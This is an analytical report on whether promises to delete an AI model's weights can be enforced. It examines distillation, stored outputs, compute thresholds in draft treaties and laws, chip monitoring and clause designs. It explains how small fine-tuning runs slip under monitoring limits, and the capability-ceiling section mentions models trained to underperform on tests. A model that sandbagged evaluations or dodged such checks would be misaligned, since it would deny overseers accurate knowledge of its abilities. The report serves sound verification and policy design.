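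A comparison of answers could still flag the retrained model, because it learned from the same data as the old one. The accusation would be wrong if the commitment covered only models trained on the old model's outputs or weights, even though the developer had regained the capability. The inspector would need evidence about the training run to find out how the developer regained it.

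## Whether monitoring of chips would reveal the new training run

Someone who wants to replace a model using distillation, stored outputs or a retained recipe has to train a new network. Training takes chips, which are harder to hide than files because they need space and power and come from only a few manufacturers. An inspector who cannot prove that a custodian has deleted its weights could therefore monitor its chips for a training run that would produce a replacement. This works only for runs that take place after monitoring starts, so it could miss a student model that the custodian had already trained.

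In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI draft a treaty that relies on this kind of monitoring. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They did not write it to enforce custody commitments, but its limits are precise enough to test on the invented developer.

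### Registered clusters and training limits

Under the draft, governments would have to declare every cluster of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. They would have to list the location, type and number of the chips within 120 days, update the list every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would fall just outside the rule, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under it.

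The draft also bans all training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the government must report all the training code and data beforehand. Nothing has to be reported for runs below 10^22.

Suppose the invented developer has deleted its model but kept four billion tokens of worked solutions. It fine-tunes a base model with 32 billion parameters on them. By the usual estimate, this takes

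6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

The draft puts the speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 of them would finish the new training run in about 34 hours. The table compares that run with training a student of the same size from random weights, and with repeating the developer's original run.

| New training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Rule in the draft |
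|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 4 billion stored tokens | 7.7 × 10^20 | 34 hours | No report or approval |
| Training from random weights on 10 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^24 | Nearly 10 years | Ban |
| Repeating the original run from the recipe | 10^25 | 50 years | Ban |

Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation. At that speed, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Training the student that starts from random weights would still take them almost four years.

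The 10^24 limit therefore covers a developer that retrains from its recipe, at least until better methods bring the compute below the limit. It also covers one that trains a large student from scratch. The limit on unregistered clusters makes the 10^24 limit harder to evade, because a run that large would take years on an unregistered cluster and few developers would wait that long.

None of the limits catches fine-tuning on stored outputs. The developer could train on its four billion tokens 13 times before reaching 10^22 FLOP. Training DeepSeek's largest student, which has 70 billion parameters, took at most about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A custodian that still has its model can distill it with just as little compute if the student starts from a base model. The Qwen3 run that used on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours, or under five days on 16 GPUs.

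The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training is more likely to stop a developer that builds a new skill than one that copies an existing skill. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 and R1-Zero together took about 142,000 GPU hours, which would be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, although reinforcement learning often uses chips less fully. A student model with 32 billion parameters could train on 520 billion tokens before it reached the limit.

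Scher and colleagues set the reporting limit at 10^22 partly because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. This argument is reasonable for a network trained from scratch, but weaker for a student model that starts from a good base model and learns from the answers of a much stronger one.

### Which limit applies to a new student of an old teacher

The draft treaty defines pre-training as the run that first sets an AI's parameters, and post-training as any run after that. Training an AI that existed before the treaty came into force also counts as post-training.

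Suppose the developer now uses its original model, which predates the treaty, to teach a network with random weights. The developer runs the old model without changing that model's weights, so it isn't training the old model. The run sets the parameters of a new AI, the student, for the first time, so under the draft's wording it is pre-training, and the limit is 10^24 FLOP. If the student starts from a finished base model instead, the run is post-training and the limit is 10^23 FLOP.

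The wording is less clear when the developer makes the student by removing layers from the old model. Such a student keeps some of the old weights, so inspectors would probably treat the run as further training of an older AI.

Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit with older models in mind. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. A treaty can't stop people from using those models, but it can stop them from making large changes. A student trained from random weights under the higher limit can learn some of an old model's abilities. With 10^24 FLOP, a 32-billion-parameter student could train on about 5.2 trillion tokens.

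Such a run would still need approval, and the inspectors would see its data. The head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the limits immediately for up to 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. The treaty is less clear about several post-training runs on one model, because neither its definitions nor its article on training has a rule for adding them up.

### Checks inside a registered data centre

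A register of chips shows how much training a developer could have done. Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting to find out what the developer actually did. The data centre records what its chips did, inspectors check the records, and the developer shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Monitoring works well for large runs. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Repeating the original run would take almost all of them, and training the student from random weights would take about 19 per cent. Fine-tuning on the stored tokens takes about 540 chip-hours, or about three minutes of the data centre's full capacity. Faults and idle chips probably waste more chip-hours than that every day.

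Inspectors could also use the chips' power use or network traffic to classify what they are doing. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry the text of a model's answers but not the data that chips exchange in a large training run. This would not prevent a run small enough to fit inside one group.

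These checks also reveal little about the teacher's part in distillation. When a model writes training text for a student, the chips do the same work as when it answers customers. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify what people are doing with an existing one.

Re-running part of a declared training run would reveal more. The developer hands over two checkpoints, the training code and the data it used between them. Inspectors repeat the training from the first checkpoint and check whether they reach the second, allowing for small rounding differences. If the developer had trained on text or targets other than those it declared, the results should differ by more than rounding would explain.

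The declared code and data could then show whether the student model was trained on a teacher's outputs. In distillation with soft targets, either the code loads a second model or the data contains lists of probabilities, so an inspector would almost certainly notice. If the student was trained only on the teacher's text, the inspector sees just questions and answers. Re-running the training can confirm that the developer used that text, but not who wrote it.

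The inspector may also need the old model to repeat the training run. If the old model scored the new model's attempts during training and was then deleted, nobody can repeat that part of the run unless the developer saved the scores.

Re-running is also hard in practice because the developer has to reveal valuable code and data. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust. They say this would be difficult, since each side would have to rule out hidden weaknesses in the other's hardware, and building such a data centre might take years of collaboration. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which only three include re-running, while seven include a register of chip locations.

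Another option is a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, which might reveal a teacher running beside the student. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

The draft would give no legal basis for most of this when a model is fine-tuned on stored outputs. Inspectors monitor all chip use in registered clusters, but a run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, and the developer doesn't have to submit its data. A custody commitment could require the custodian to declare every training run, however small, but that would help only if the custodian had no chips outside those clusters.

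### Small clusters outside the register

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an agreement into three tasks: preventing the use of registered chips to break the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain possible as the compute needed for a violation falls, but they expect the third to become unworkable because small sites look like ordinary buildings and employ few people who might report them.

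Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is about the power used by 10,000 H100s. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 5,000 H100s need as much power as 5,500 American homes, so 16 H100s need about as much as 18 homes. Scher and colleagues expect that finding fewer than 100 chips would be quite difficult.

Ownership records cover more chips than satellite images do. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the data centres for 15 per cent of the chips, but it looked only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner.

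The search would do little to reveal fine-tuning anyway, because the draft permits an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the limit to eight, but this would only lengthen the 34-hour run to about 67 hours.

The limit on memory is more useful. Standard training methods keep about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, or about 510 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters. That fits within the 1,280 GB of memory on 16 H100s, and Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model of this size on 16 processors. A model with a trillion parameters, like the invented developer's original, would need about 16 TB. Fine-tuning all the weights of a base model that large would normally require a registered cluster.

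### Whose compute counts

These calculations include only the computation used to train the student. A regulator could also count the computation used for earlier models, which would make the fine-tuned student's total much larger. The table assumes that this student's base model was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens.

| What the count includes | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 7.7 × 10^20 |
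| Also the teacher's work in writing the 4 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Also the pretraining of the base model | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Also the training of the teacher | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The first row seems to apply under the MIRI draft, which defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters. Generating text with the teacher does not optimise any parameters. The article on training limits also has no rule on the teacher's compute.

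The EU's AI Act counts compute more broadly. If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, that helps to decide which models count as general-purpose. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

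Under Recital 111 of the Act, the "cumulative" count covers activities and methods intended to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". On a plain reading, this gives the third row of the table. The count includes the tiny amount of compute the teacher uses to write the text, but the recital doesn't mention the teacher's own training. The student would be a general-purpose model well below the limit for systemic risk.

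In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines with an annex on training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must count the compute used for pre-training, generating data and fine-tuning. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the count for a distilled model includes the compute used to create the original model. A smaller version of a general-purpose model therefore remains a general-purpose model. If the same count applies to the higher limit of 10^25, the student exceeds that limit and moves to the last row.

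That legal summary describes distilled models as smaller variants of larger ones. This description fits a custodian that shrinks its own model more obviously than an outsider that fine-tunes another company's base model on answers it has collected.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes the most inclusive rule for counting the compute used to produce a model. He argues for closing off development of smarter-than-human general AI, with a worldwide limit of, for example, 10^27 FLOP per model. A distilled model's total includes both its own training and that of the larger model that supplied data. To find the total, a regulator traces back every computation that could have affected the model, including those used to generate any text that another model wrote. The tracing stops where a human has significantly changed the input.

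Aguirre's rule prevents a developer from making a model look smaller by spreading the work over several models. But it would give DeepSeek's smallest student a higher count than R1, even though the student is far weaker, because the student's count would include R1's. The rule would also cover developers that never queried another model, if their web data contained model-written answers, as DeepSeek's did, and people had not significantly changed them.

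Counting only the compute used to train the student makes a good copy look much less capable than it is, while counting all of the teacher's makes a poor copy look as capable as the teacher. For a custody commitment, overestimating the student is usually less harmful, because a high count can lead to a test of what the student can do, whereas a student with a low count may never be tested.

### The unreleased teacher

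Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a developer could avoid a compute limit. It could train a large model above the limit, keep it private, and sell a smaller model distilled from it that falls below the limit. They note that this plan's success depends heavily on whether regulators verify compute reports and check for models that developers use only internally.

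If a developer distills a large model into a smaller one and then deletes the large one, the regulator finds only the smaller model. If chip monitoring was already in place when the developer trained the large model, there should at least be a record of that training run. If it wasn't, the regulator has to rely on the developer's own records.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. Regulators could apply the rules to any student whose teacher was above the compute limit, regardless of the student's own compute. The Commission's later guidelines have a similar effect. Alternatively, regulators could lower the limit for distilled models by the same factor that distillation reduces training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this factor is up to about ten, which would reduce the EU's limit for such models from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP.

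The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak. Several of the examples compare the sizes of teacher and student, such as a student 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. But training compute depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of parameters, so a model with a tenth of the parameters needs as much compute if it trains on ten times as much text. The paper's graph of training compute shows the best distilled models matching ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, which is only a 2.5-fold saving. Some of the larger savings come from reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from trial and error and are a poor guide to language models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings.

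Better measurements would probably not produce a single correct factor. Thinking Machines Lab estimated a saving of 50 to 100 times for mathematics, while Busbridge and colleagues found no saving in pretraining once the student had enough compute of its own. Lowering the MIRI draft's reporting limit tenfold, from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP, would also have little effect in the invented example, because one pass through the stored tokens takes only 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

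### Why the count depends on knowing the teacher

Chip records can give an inspector a fair estimate of the compute that went into the student. To add the teacher's compute, the inspector must also know that there was a teacher, which model it was, and how much compute its developer used to train it. A custodian knows all of this about its own model. An outsider may know which model it queried, but many companies don't publish their training compute, so even an honest outsider could only estimate the total.

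Four billion tokens of worked solutions would certainly make an inspector suspect that a model wrote them, since a person writing 2,000 words a day would need some 4,000 years to produce the equivalent three billion words. But the inspector would still have to find out whether that model was the deleted one or a smaller one that anyone may use, and the student's training would leave the same chip records in both cases. If the smaller model had taken 10^24 FLOP to train, the student's count would be about 2.9 × 10^24, well below the EU's limit for systemic risk. With the deleted model as the teacher, the count would be 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the limit.

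The inspector would therefore need the developer's data records or one of the tests that trace a student model to its teacher. Without either, a cumulative limit depends on developers honestly reporting which teacher models they used.

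## How laws and draft agreements treat derived models

Drafters can attach a legal duty to a weights file, to the models derived from it, to the method of making them, or to what a model can do. A student model may fall under one kind of rule but not the others. Most government rules so far cover the weights file and its copies. New York passed a law that named distillation, but removed that clause before the law took effect.

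### Rules for the file and its copies

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department introduced an export control on model weights as part of a larger rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Companies would have needed a licence to send many countries the weights of the most powerful closed models, trained with more than 10^26 operations. The control did not apply to weights that anyone could download. It also did not cover a model's answers, so a foreign customer could have collected them for distillation without breaching it. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it was rescinding the framework.

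California came close to a rule that also covered modified copies. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* applied mainly to "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also applied to any "covered model derivative". Pistillo and Villalobos list the four things this term meant:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
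- a copy that someone had changed after training in some way other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software.

Under the bill, a copy fine-tuned with more than a set amount of computation counted as a new covered model. Every kind of derived model in the bill started from a copy, and the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of an existing model. A student trained from random weights is not a copy, so the bill would have covered it only if its own training crossed the limit for covered models.

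*SB 1047* would have barred developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut down both. Because of this gap, a developer could have shut down the original and every copy but continued to run a student with much the same abilities.

An earlier version of the bill, from May 2024, might have covered more students. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it included models trained with enough computing power to reasonably be expected to show "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This wording still tied expected performance to computing power, so a student trained with little of it could have fallen outside the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he questioned whether a law should rely on the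 cost and amount of computation rather than on a system's actual risks.

### New York's clause on distillation

New York's legislature went further in the RAISE Act, which the governor signed on 19 December 2025. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the original act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models made from them by "knowledge distillation" if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as supervised training in which a larger model, or its output, is used to produce a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

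A custodian could have stayed outside this definition by training a student as large as its teacher, which would not be smaller, or one that copied only a single dangerous skill, which would not have equivalent capabilities. The $5 million floor was also high, as the invented developer's costs show, although its model used 10^25 FLOP, too little for the act to cover. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on four billion stored tokens costs about $1,600. Training the student from random weights on 10 trillion tokens costs about $4 million, still below the floor. The bill would reach about $6 million only if the developer also ran the old model over all that text to supply soft targets.

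New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act, negotiated with lawmakers, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act drops the distillation clause and the cost threshold for frontier models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version follows California's 2025 law on which models it covers. California's definition adds the computation for later modifications to that of the original training run, so a fine-tuned copy's total includes its parent's computation, while the total for a student trained from random weights starts from zero. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

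Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's assessment of the act before the amendment, called the act's treatment of distillation a trap. The firm also pointed out that New York has no practical way to get records or collect penalties from a Chinese developer with no US presence, so the act might burden only American companies. That objection applies to any state law on derived models.

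### Orders to delete algorithms

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete algorithms because of the data used to develop them. In 2019, it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data taken from Facebook users and "any algorithms or equations" that originated from it "in whole or in part". In 2021, it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models "developed in whole or in part using" its users' biometric data. Later orders covered children's data collected by a weight-loss app and face recognition in Rite Aid's pharmacies.

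These orders are the closest thing in US law to a working rule on derived models. They cover whatever the company built with the data, whether or not the product contains a copy of it. If applied to distillation, the same wording would cover any student model trained on a model's outputs, however small their share of the training data.

The FTC's deletion orders do not settle whether a company must also delete a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Suppose Everalbum had used its face recognition model to label a million new photos, then trained a second model on the labels. One could argue that the company had developed the second model "in part" with the original users' data, but the order did not mention a model's outputs. To confirm the deletion, the FTC relied mainly on a sworn statement from Everalbum. Each order binds only the company it names, usually for 20 years, and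 creates no general duty for AI developers.

### US measures against distillation in 2026

The distillation campaigns against US models have drawn the attention of Congress and the White House. In April 2026, the Trump administration promised to act against foreign companies that exploit American models (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). The same month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the bill would have officials name Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models through improper querying. The government would then consider sanctions under emergency economic powers, or place the organisations on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may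 supply to them. A House committee report also called for treating model extraction as industrial espionage and referring cases to the Justice Department.

The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. Hansen argues that it would keep new technology out of foreign hands and give the United States more time to develop its models safely. Sanctions might discourage future campaigns, but they cannot remove a skill that a student model has already learned. Hansen also defines distillation as something companies do through false accounts, which fits the alleged campaigns but leaves out developers who use the same method on their own models.

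A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, was introduced in October 2026. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to work with companies on an official definition of "AI distillation attacks" and on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation attacks reward stealing over innovation.

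The executive branch has done less than it promised. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the executive branch had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the subject.

Even if Congress passed both bills, they would hardly affect a custody commitment, because they concern outsiders who take a model's outputs without permission. A custodian doesn't need permission to train on text from its own model.

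### The ban on assistance in the nuclear treaty

In Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them, or control over them, to anyone. They also promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a state without nuclear weapons to make or otherwise acquire them.

A non-transfer commitment for AI could include promises not to transfer model weights and not to assist other developers. If it banned only transfer, a custodian could keep its weights and still sell a foreign developer a few billion tokens of worked solutions, hand over its training recipe, or lend its engineers. A ban on assistance would cover all three.

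The effect of such a ban on ordinary sales is less clear. A custodian that offers public access to its model may unknowingly help a customer distil it. On a strict reading of "in any way", the custodian would have to stop selling to anyone who might do this. A ban that covered only deliberate help would not address outsiders who hide what they are doing. The nuclear treaty has a similar tension, because it also affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties.

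Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor guide for a deletion promise because it does not restrict what a nuclear-weapon state builds for itself. The protocol on blinding laser weapons has the same limitation. It bars member states from using or transferring such weapons but, as Scher and colleagues observe, does not prohibit testing them. They also note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving.

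### Restrictions on research and methods in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft restricts making new models by limiting compute and controlling methods, but it does not require anyone to delete existing models. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes "data curation, data generation" and training algorithms, but excludes methods that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting.

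Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a list that the treaty's technical body maintains. Inspectors check the training code against this list before they approve a run. The technical body could leave distillation off the list, or allow it only with certain teacher models. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had no such list in its article on training, and under it a run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

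A list of techniques controls distillation with soft targets better than distillation from text, because only the use of soft targets is visible in the training code. Controlling distillation from text would also require rules on where training text may come from. The list has no effect on runs below 10^22 FLOP, such as the invented developer's fine-tuning run on stored outputs.

The draft also bans or controls research that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it. This would probably cover research into a new distillation method that needs far less compute, but not the use of a published method to distil a model, because that is not research. Governments that join must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. This rule resembles the nuclear treaty's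 ban on assistance, but it applies to research, not to the supply of a model's outputs.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary for any limit on compute to last. They try to keep the restriction narrow by allowing work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robotics.

### Five possible clauses

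A custody commitment could borrow from any of these texts. The table shows which ways of regaining a capability each type of clause would cover if the custodian complied.

| Clause | Distillation before deletion | Training on stored outputs | Retraining from the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file alone | No | No | No |
| The file and any model trained on its outputs | Yes | Yes | Only if the recipe contains the old model's outputs |
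| A ban on keeping outputs and recipes | No, because the student already exists | Yes | Yes |
| A capability ceiling, checked by tests | Yes, if the student reaches the ceiling | Yes, if the new model reaches the ceiling | Yes, if the new model reaches the ceiling |
| A cap on later training | No, if training ended before the cap began | Only for large runs | Yes, until better methods bring the run under the cap |

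The clauses also differ in what inspectors would need to see and in how much legitimate work they would prevent.

### Covering models trained on the outputs

A clause that covers the old model's students closes the most obvious gap in a promise that covers only the model's files. Read literally, however, it covers far too much, and would count DeepSeek's base model as a student of OpenAI's models because its web data included their answers. Under the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part", almost any new model trained on recent web pages might count as derived from every popular model before it. A workable clause would probably be limited to text that the custodian itself generated with the old model or took from its logs.

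The drafters must also decide how many generations of derived models to include. Developers often use one model to write or grade training data for the next. If the clause covered students of students, a company that deleted one model might have to delete every product that came after it. If the clause covered only the first generation, the company could train a student, use it to teach another model, and keep only that last model.

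The clause would mainly burden small distilled models, which companies sell because they are cheap to run. Many of these models may lack the skill that caused the concern. The clause would even forbid a student that a developer trained in order to remove a dangerous ability, as Lee and colleagues did with their random-start students. Exempting students that fail a test of the relevant skill would help but would require reliable tests.

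To enforce this clause, inspectors would need the code and data from every later training run, including very small ones. They could use tests that trace a student to its teacher as a second check, but those tests miss some students and misidentify some independent models as students. The clause would not bind customers who had collected the model's answers unless their contracts with the custodian included it.

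### Banning stored outputs and recipes

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for banning ingredients as well as weapons. It restricts the production, retention and transfer of certain listed chemicals. A custody commitment could likewise forbid the custodian from keeping text generated by the old model or the recipe for training it.

Worked solutions are harder to find than chemicals, which take up space and come from factories, because 9 GB of them fits on a memory stick. Even after searching every disk the company owns and employees' homes, an inspector could not be sure that no copy remained. Part of the recipe also exists only in people's memories. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and keeping track of where they work, which may be feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. Interviews could reveal a secret attempt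 to retrain a model, but the researchers would still know how to do it.

This clause conflicts with the developer's other work. A company that deletes one model usually trains the next with much of the same code, so it could not destroy the recipe without stopping its whole business. It also has business reasons to keep its logs. Regulators often want developers to keep records too. SB 1047, for example, would have required a developer to keep its safety protocol for five years after the model was no longer available. Inspectors also need samples of the old model's text to trace the student models trained on it.

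A ban on publishing recipes would go further. It would have a US precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts information on certain nuclear topics from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. A ban on AI recipes would end open projects like Ai2's OLMo, but it could not recall the recipes Ai2 has already published.

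A ban on keeping outputs and recipes makes most sense for a developer that is leaving the field, or as part of a general halt to training, because in both cases nobody has a legitimate use for the recipe.

### A ceiling on capability

A capability ceiling is the most direct way to address what people fear. The custodian promises that none of its models will exceed a certain score on tests of, for example, finding flaws in software. The limit applies however the models were trained, so nobody has to prove that one model was derived from another.

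The EU's AI Act already uses capability as a legal test, though for a different purpose. The Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators may judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. The provider may still sell a model that meets the test.

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities instead of compute. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. A capability ceiling can therefore be enforced only after the new model exists, when the custodian may already have copied or used it.

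Inspectors would need a complete list of the custodian's models, because a dangerous model left off the list would not be tested. They would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and keeps the weights secret. They warn that current chips may not be secure enough against a determined government, and that the science of testing models is still at an early stage. A developer could also train a model to underperform on the tests, or keep it just below the ceiling and add the missing skill later by training it on a few thousand stored answers. Inspectors would have to fine-tune the model themselves to find out how close it is to the ceiling.

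The burden of a ceiling depends on the skill it limits. A model that can find software flaws is as useful to people who fix them as to people who exploit them, so a strict ceiling on that skill would also deprive defenders. The ceiling may also become outdated. If other developers' ordinary products passed it within a year, it would stop the custodian from selling comparable products without making the world safer.

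### A cap on later training

A cap on later training would prevent a custodian from repeating a large run, but not from fine-tuning an existing base model on stored outputs. This is the easiest clause to enforce for large runs because inspectors need access to chips and to records of how the custodian uses them, but don't need to know anything about the old model.

The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP becomes less effective as training methods improve. The hypothetical developer's original run used ten times that much compute. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the developer could repeat the result within the limit after about two years. If it falls twentyfold each year, that would take about nine months.

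The cap also restricts every other large model the custodian might train, whatever its purpose. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A general cap would be a heavy restriction for a company promising to delete a single model, and few would accept it unless their competitors did the same.

### Whether a promise about the file alone is worth having

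A promise that covers only the weights file would not block any of the three ways of regaining the capability. It burdens little besides sales of the model, but it is still hard to verify.

The case for such a promise is that it stops immediate use. If the custodian destroys every copy, nobody can run the model that day, steal its weights or restore it from a backup. A developer that kept only the recipe would need two or three months to rebuild the model, and at $3 an hour for each H100, the main training run alone would cost about $21 million. A run of that size leaves records and involves many employees, any of whom might report it. The delay could give a government time to respond, or software companies time to fix the flaws the old model could find.

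A promise that covers only the weights is also simple to apply. If a copy of the weights turns up, the custodian has broken the promise, and nobody has to argue about what counts as a derived model. Developers are also more likely to accept this narrow promise than a broad one that threatens their other products.

The argument against a promise to delete a model is that it can look much stronger than it is. Deletion causes the longest delay for a developer that prepared nothing, which probably needed restraining least. A developer that trained a student model beforehand loses no time. One that stored four billion tokens of worked solutions can fine-tune an existing base model in 34 hours for the price of a laptop. The public may still believe that the capability is gone, and governments may relax their monitoring. Deletion can also destroy the evidence that inspectors would need to trace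 a student model, unless they collected it in advance.

The value of a promise to delete a model's weights depends on whom it is meant to restrain. If thieves or a hostile government might seize the weights, deleting them removes a real risk, even if the custodian keeps everything else secure. If people fear what the custodian itself might do, the promise delays the custodian by a few months at most, and sometimes not at all. The custodian could easily make the promise less misleading by declaring which student models, stored outputs and training records it has kept.
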